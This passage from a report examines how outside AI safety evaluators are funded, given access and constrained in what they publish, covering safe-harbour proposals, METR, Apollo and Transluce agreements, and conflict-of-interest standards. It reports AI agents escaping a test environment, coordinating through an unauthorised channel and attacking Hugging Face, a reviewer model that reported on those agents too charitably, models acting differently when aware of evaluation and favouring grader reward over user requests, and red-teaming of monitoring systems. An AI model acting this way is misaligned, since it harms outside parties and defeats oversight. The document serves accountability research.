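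Free tokens also complicate METR's claim to financial independence. Although they aren't income, they free up donations for salaries and other costs, so METR's budget would be tighter if a lab stopped supplying them. Losing access to unreleased models would be a more serious threat, because METR can't buy that access.

### Terms of service and the safe harbour

Labs' terms of service forbid many things that safety researchers need to do. For example, to find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, researchers have to ask it. An automated system that looks for dangerous requests may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, and the lab can suspend the researcher's account.

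In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its images plagiarised existing work. The lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

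The paper withheld most of the other cases to protect the people involved, so it is hard to judge how common suspensions were. It described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but a researcher can't know that in advance, and losing an account may stop several other projects. The paper's evidence came from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it left out anyone too worried to start.

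Some of those who did go ahead became more cautious, choosing milder attacks or sharing results only with close contacts. The researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. If so, a lab could shape the research on its models by responding first to people it knows, even if it never turned down a critical project.

Researchers also worried about being sued under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts ways of getting around technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company had argued that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking. Unlike the Times, a doctoral student usually can't afford lawyers to contest such a claim.

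The paper proposed that companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta had reserved for themselves in their security policies. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would avoid suspending these researchers' accounts and offer a transparent appeal if it suspended one by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that companies did not choose who evaluated their models.

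Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarised the paper's finding that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, three of the paper's authors, also took the proposal to policymakers. Their *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) argued that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who exposed flaws.

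Labs have since adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research in 2024, but recipients of its research credits must still follow its usage policies. In its FAQ, OpenAI tells researchers who think their work got them banned to appeal through the help centre. OpenAI decides the outcome, and the answer gives no deadline or criteria.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes that reward people for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network, some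 of whom might work only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asked researchers to notify it before publishing a security flaw, though it said it supported their right to publish.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the 2024 proposal. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign it promise "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models. The access includes the models' written reasoning, where it exists, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing private data. A company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

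These promises are much stronger than a thousand dollars in credits, but they protect only the evaluators a company accepts, so a researcher who has only an ordinary account gains little from them. The company must publish its selection criteria, but it still writes them, and it need not offer this access for models that count as similarly safe to an earlier one. The Code is also voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act.

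### What open-weight models can replace

Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission. They can examine its activations, fine-tune it to be dangerous and keep the same version for as long as they need it, even if the developer goes bankrupt or dislikes their findings. The developer may still keep some legal control through the licence. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property lawsuits.

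Several of the companies with the worst safety grades give outsiders the deepest access to their models. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F overall and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-, but all four publish model weights. DeepSeek also releases snapshots from partway through training, which closed labs rarely share. Anthropic, which got the highest grade, a C+, doesn't give most researchers comparable access.

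There is little firm evidence on which models safety researchers use. The 2024 safe harbour proposal reported an impression, without a count of studies, that most independent testing focused on Llama 2 and ChatGPT. Researchers could run Llama 2 without risking an account, while ChatGPT was powerful and had millions of users. Much has changed since then, but researchers still face a trade-off between accessible models and important ones.

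Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at "only several months", whereas *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives 6 to 12 months. Both rely on research from 2024 or 2025, so neither measures the gap at the end of 2026.

For much basic research, a lag of this size hardly matters. Someone developing a method for finding deception inside a model can use a year-old model, as long as it sometimes deceives people. Open models are also the natural choice for studying their own risks, including whether developers can make safeguards that survive malicious fine-tuning.

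The lag matters much more when the danger comes from a new ability. In April 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos because of its hacking skills. If open models were 6 to 12 months behind, outside researchers would have had to wait until between October 2026 and April 2027 to study similar skills in a model they could inspect. By then, attackers could have downloaded the same open model, and the closed labs would presumably have built stronger ones.

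Researchers also can't use open models to answer questions about a particular closed product. Testing an open model, however good, wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards worked.

Even general findings about open-weight models may not apply to closed ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a robot that cares for patients. The median rate of safety violations was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones.

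Differences in age or size may explain some of the gap in violation rates between open and closed models. One old closed model, a version of GPT-3.5, had a violation rate of 93.3%, so keeping a model closed doesn't by itself make it safe. The figures come from one unusual task, and the gap could be smaller elsewhere, but they are a good reason to test a closed model directly before drawing conclusions about it. For methods that use activations, usually only the lab can do this. An outside group that develops a lie detector on an open model, for example, might have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI to try it on their models.

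### Public and philanthropic computing

Open weights are of limited use to researchers who can't afford the hardware to run them, and the largest models need many expensive chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argued that academics had the expertise and independence to scrutinise such models but lacked the computing power. It proposed giving them structured access, in which the developer runs the model and lets approved researchers study it. Researchers then don't have to pay for the hardware, but the developer decides who gets access.

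Researchers can use public computers such as Isambard-AI, part of Britain's AI Research Resource, to run or fine-tune an open-weight model without its developer's help. They can't run a closed model on public hardware unless the lab gives them the weights.

The US equivalent, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), also distributes resources from companies, including some credits from AI developers, so researchers can get lab support through a public programme. The labs have less control over this support if NAIRR chooses the recipients. The safe harbour paper proposed that NAIRR also help approve researchers for protected access to the labs' models. It warned that this would be less effective if companies could limit the list of partner organisations or exclude their critics.

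Philanthropists can also pay for computing. Coefficient Giving's $600,000 computing grant to Epoch AI is 600 times the size of OpenAI's largest research awards. With that much money, Epoch doesn't have to ask labs for credits. If it spends the grant on API calls to closed models, much of the money will go to the labs, which can still set the price and close the account. If it rents chips to run open models, it won't need the labs' permission, but it will be studying different models from those most people use.

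## Outside evaluators: who pays, who grants access and who controls publication

An evaluator that can rent chips still needs a lab's permission to test the lab's unreleased models, and the lab usually wants some control over the report in return. Between 2024 and 2026, evaluators won much better terms for publishing their findings. METR did its first evaluations in secret, but at the end of the period it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's warning thresholds. Evaluators made much less progress in securing reliable access. Except where the EU AI Act applied, a lab could still decide who got access, what they could examine and whether they got access again.

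### From secret pilots to published reports

METR regarded its early evaluations of the labs' models as pilots and said they weren't audits. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with too little access to evaluate the models properly. METR also worried that its existence might reassure people too much, by leading them to think that it officially oversaw the labs and would raise the alarm if it saw something seriously wrong.

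An Anthropic employee, pressed on why the company hadn't committed to strong outside auditing, said that no third party could yet carry out such an audit. METR staff, however, thought the labs' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger problem than METR's own capacity. Both may have been right, since an evaluator that rarely gets deep access has little chance to learn how to use it.

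By 2025, outside testing before release had become fairly routine at OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and said it had given testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. But a lab that controls the schedule can weaken an evaluation by giving testers too little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR got less time with o3 and o4-mini than it had with an earlier model, o1. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models, so its results may have understated what they could do.

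OpenAI also controlled what its evaluators could publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with evaluators, which required them to submit anything they wanted to publish for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR, Apollo and others had published reports after this review. But the contracts also made their own terms confidential, along with the outputs of any model OpenAI hadn't yet released. If an evaluator found a serious flaw in a model that OpenAI then shelved, the evaluator would have needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the flaw or to explain why it couldn't.

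Anthropic wrote reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and METR published reviews of these reports, the first in October 2025. In that review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods wouldn't be reliable if a developer tried to game the process.

For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions and promised a further review if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinion. This guards against a lab getting a favourable review of one document and publishing another. That spring a METR staff member also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses.

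METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, applied the same approach to four labs at once. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each lab, then a public report. The labs decided which non-public facts the public report could disclose, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions.

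METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, whether or not a lab was about to release anything, so it could catch problems in models that only the lab's staff used.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and the two organisations published the results in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

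Redwood's only contributor to the investigation was its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who worked as a contractor to METR alongside two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises. After they wrote up their findings, including the gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, up from 285. This suggests that a lab will sometimes grant more access when the alternative is a published report that describes what was missing.

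OpenAI still chose the investigation's seven questions and the period it covered. Fortune (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigation left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. At least one reader argued that outsiders should investigate those too.

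The investigators also couldn't experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted even its own researchers' access. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and described their behaviour too charitably. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

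OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

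METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions but didn't identify the affected passages.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It drew on the METR and Redwood findings, but METR hadn't seen it beforehand and hadn't agreed to check it. A reader who knows only that METR "investigated the incident" could easily assume that METR vouched for OpenAI's account.

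### The agreements of autumn 2026

The incident led the labs to promise more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication.

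Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Agreement | Staff | Length | Subject | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
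| Anthropic and METR | 6 | Ongoing | Anthropic's safety practices and the risks from its models | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies tokens, equipment and workspace |
| OpenAI and Apollo | 6 | 4 months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | no figure | no figure | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then probably a test of monitoring | METR takes no fee but accepts free credits |
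| OpenAI and Transluce | no figure | 6 weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | no figure | no figure | What happens inside models during training | Unclear |

The next table shows what each evaluator can see and what the lab can keep out of its reports.

| Agreement | Access | What the lab can keep out | Power to delay |
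|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to an employee's, including internal tools | Confidential information, but Anthropic has no veto | METR's first report appeared a week after the work ended |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Confidential information, and unconfirmed findings from staff conversations | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
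| OpenAI and METR | Snapshots from the training run, with records of the model's behaviour | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models with their full reasoning, and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The models' internal workings | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

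Anthropic offered METR broader access than OpenAI offered anyone. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't block METR's reports, as Boero pointed out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

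OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows for more working time than METR's first big assessment of Anthropic took. The agreement covers six people for four months, or 24 months of work if all of them work full time. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about six and a half months of work. But Apollo has to use its time on four agreed questions, while the METR team at Anthropic has a much wider brief.

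#### The first reports from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a right to redact can keep from readers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems start to improve their successors with little human help, safety work may not keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

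METR could state this conclusion freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason that many safety advocates would share. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

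Under its agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR believes and roughly what is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had described its redaction right as narrow when it announced the METR team. The assessment began in August, before that announcement, so later reports may contain more evidence.

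A second report, published the same day, is better evidence that METR can contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement was fairly mild, but it concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Under the terms in the contract extracts OpenAI published in 2025, METR would have needed written approval to publish it.

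#### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

OpenAI's terms had also improved in the year since it published those extracts. Apollo and Transluce could now announce the conditions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its own limits in public as essential to the deal. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even if that evidence supports an unfavourable conclusion.

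Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce will record the conditions of the assessment using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations.

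Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but one old restriction still bars it from publishing any results about that model. The Foundation's committee will see the results and could act on them.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is according to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

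Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for two days during a training run. If the monitoring records show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to the usual redactions. If there are no records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

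The rule is meant to stop an evaluator from publishing rumours about a company's safety, which is sensible because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But employees are most useful to an investigator when they know things that nobody wrote down, and Apollo will find those things hardest to publish.

Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. An employee with a concern about their managers would probably look for someone else to tell. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

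### Paid and unpaid evaluation

METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free credits. It estimated that it used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation, more than three times the largest gift of access that MATS lists. METR could still have paid for those credits with less than 0.6% of the $71 million it had recently raised.

METR would have had more trouble buying the other things OpenAI supplied. OpenAI let the investigators run its models at ten times the initial speed, up to 400 million tokens a minute, and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its usual safeguards. METR called the removal of one set of these safeguards crucial. Even an evaluator that paid for every token would still have relied on OpenAI's willingness to provide this access.

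OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or credits, and that some declined. It never made payment depend on the results. One assessor it named was Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a for-profit security company that tests models for frontier labs. Irregular has a particular reason to want repeat business, because so few companies build frontier models that it can't easily replace a lost customer.

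Paid evaluation still has advantages. When METR tests a model for free, charitable donors cover a safety cost for one of the richest companies in the world, with money that could have funded research no company would pay for. OpenAI argues that the field needs stable funding to have enough qualified assessors, and fees are one obvious source. But the lab that pays also chooses the evaluator, which Brundage's rule that labs should pay for evaluations but not select the evaluator would prevent.

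Some evaluators also have products to sell. Apollo advertises a monitoring tool called Watcher, and one of its four questions at OpenAI is whether anyone would detect a model's reasoning about subversion. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring is weak might help sell Watcher, while a reassuring finding might please a potential customer. These opposing incentives don't predict which way Apollo would err, but readers of its report should know about the product.

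Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI looks more like that of a supplier. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to study OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and it will publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this resembled contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire could do excellent safety work on these terms, but it would not be an independent assessor in the usual sense.

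Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a similar question. The two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in clients trusting the models it is helping to evaluate.

#### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about a paid evaluation concerned Epoch AI, the research group that now gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems meant to measure how well AI systems can reason. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work.

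OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Unlike its competitors, it could see the problems and most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and some might have refused to take part if they had. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors.

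Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and it began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, lower than the score OpenAI had reported in December. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power. Still, Epoch could have withheld the lower score if it had wanted to protect its customer's result.

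Epoch did lasting damage to its reputation by disclosing the funding late, even though nobody showed that the money had changed a result. Disclosure in the original paper would have prevented most of the trouble, but Epoch had signed away the right to include it. OpenAI's evaluators later signed similar contracts, whose terms were themselves confidential.

### Whether an embedded evaluator is a real check

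Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges objected that METR's staff have friends at the labs, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that free tokens are worth a lot of money. METR had acknowledged the social ties and that it works from a building shared with some lab employees. Gyges also thought Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was badly misleading, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't make them leave.

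The last of these objections is the hardest to answer. Even if METR moved to another building, hired more people and paid for its tokens, Anthropic could still end the arrangement. While the arrangement lasts, Anthropic can cite METR's presence as a sign that it takes safety seriously. An evaluator in this position may give a lab more credibility than the evaluator's powers justify, even if everything it publishes is true.

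Gyges wrote before METR had published anything under the new arrangement, though, and was too pessimistic about what METR would be able to say. METR has since said publicly that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold and that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. An evaluator that existed only for show would have left out such unwelcome statements. But they don't show what METR would do if it found something that could cost Anthropic billions.

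The complaints about OpenAI are more specific. Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz also judged that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, and noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the earlier, stronger pledge.

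These critics are right that the agreements fall short of the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite in four credible groups.

Apollo defends embedding by arguing that tests of a finished model come too late. Some of its evidence comes from earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. The two organisations also found that during one kind of training, models increasingly favoured what the grader seemed to reward over what users had asked for. If evaluators see only the final model, a system that has learned to recognise tests may get a reassuring score. Comparing snapshots from the whole training run gives them a better chance of noticing when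 the problem began.

The Hugging Face incident supports this argument in another way. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. In May, two months before the attack, 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) had argued for testing unreleased models.

Apollo's argument shows that outside evaluators need to work inside the labs, but not that the labs should choose them. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would see the same training runs as Apollo without needing the lab's permission. But in late 2026 there were few such inspectors, and the Illinois audits wouldn't start until 2028. In the meantime, if outside evaluators refused on principle to embed, the labs would be left to check themselves.

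Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can yet "audit" whether a lab will keep control of its models, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, said outside investigators should instead behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers could then see which evaluators were rigorous, and a lab would gain less by inviting a friendly one. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report had come close to this, and told those who read it carefully that "your interpretation of what it means is about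 as good as mine".

METR's November assessment of Anthropic omits most of the best evidence. METR spent far longer inside Anthropic than at OpenAI, and much of what it saw was commercially valuable, so there was more to redact. It may often be true that as embedded evaluators get closer to a lab's most sensitive work, the lab lets them publish less of their evidence, and readers have to rely more on their judgment and independence.

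OpenAI's next round of agreements will show whether the November terms were a first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

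## Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators

Anthropic removed some evidence from METR's November assessment, and METR wrote that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations". Another evaluator with the same evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion, so it matters whether anyone who wrote the assessment had a reason to favour Anthropic.

Evaluators have written their own conflict-of-interest rules. The best-known set, AEF-1, can show whether a lab controls an evaluator or employs its staff during an evaluation. It is much weaker at revealing conflicts from lab jobs the staff used to have or hope to get.

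### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR contributed to the standard. Two of the best-known evaluators therefore helped write the rules for judging their own independence. Young professions often write their own rules, but outsiders have reason to read these closely.

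Under AEF-1, a company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator of its system. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that bear on the evaluation, including shareholdings, such as a stake in the evaluator owned by one of the company's competitors. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. The evaluator publishes its answers in a checklist, as METR did with its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026.

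The rule on control bans it outright, but the rules on shares and employment seem to require only disclosure. An evaluator whose staff also worked for the lab could apparently comply by disclosing it. A completed checklist therefore doesn't show that an evaluator has no conflicts, and readers still have to look at the answers.

### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs. More than 100 people signed the open letter at first, and the number later passed 200. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. They wanted at least the following:

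1. **Independence.** Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier labs should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each lab should bring in more than one organisation and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the lab's staff.
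3. **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak directly to the lab's board. Labs could redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Labs should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
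5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the lab's own senior risk staff can see, and should be able to talk to employees one to one.

Labs can easily accept the ban on payment that depends on findings, which OpenAI said it already followed. But under the ban, evaluators could still hope for a second contract. The secure funding that the signatories demanded would help, though they didn't specify who should provide it.

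Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture doesn't meet the letter's conditions. The day after the letter, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay Accenture to evaluate it. The two companies have a joint business group, which is the kind of commercial tie the signatories wanted to rule out. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

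Under Anthropic's own definition of independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet this definition, because it is large enough to easily do without Anthropic's fee. The letter is stricter because a firm can want to please a customer without needing the customer's money to survive.

### METR's test

METR tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and discloses the ones that remain in its reports. Bak-Coleman quotes the test in METR's policy for deciding which conflicts matter. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

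The test resembles American auditors' idea of independence in appearance. It can also cover ties that a checklist might omit, such as a close friendship or a recent quarrel. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people who have worked around the labs for years may see a tie as normal when a member of the public would find it alarming.

METR disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The review, published in October 2026, covered part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after comments from the company but changed none of its conclusions. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new access terms, and expected different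 terms in future.

That disclosure helps, but it can't fully make up for the veto. Readers see only the reviews that a lab allows, so they can't tell from one published review whether the lab has blocked others. Evaluators need the right to publish, and the editorial control that the open letter demands would give them that right.

Evaluators set different limits on their funding. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts it from governments, including support from AISI and a small contract with the EU AI Office. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, or charities acting for them, at 10% of the organisation's annual total. The cap makes it easier to publish something a customer dislikes, because an organisation could survive losing a tenth of its revenue. FAR.AI also says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

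### Bak-Coleman's objections

In November 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman published the post that traced links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) had reported similar complaints in September, when it said critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. After Bak-Coleman's post, people involved in the Forum's work pointed to AEF-1 as evidence that the Forum had rules on independence.

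*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responded on 3 December with a list of loopholes in the standard. Bak-Coleman complained that the standard ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references were about AI, and about a third were to its authors' own work. The standard is 19 pages long, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors runs to about a page. METR, Transluce and the Forum don't appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

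Bak-Coleman mainly argues that the checklist's specific questions would miss several obvious conflicts. This seems right, but AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant potential conflicts. An evaluator who followed it conscientiously would disclose most of Bak-Coleman's examples. The loopholes matter most when an evaluator is careless or doesn't think a tie is relevant.

#### Former jobs and job offers

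The employment question covers only people who work for the lab or a direct competitor while they evaluate the lab. Someone who left the lab last month or has an offer to start there next month can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but disclosed the job talks in its own report, even though the checklist didn't specifically cover that kind of conflict.

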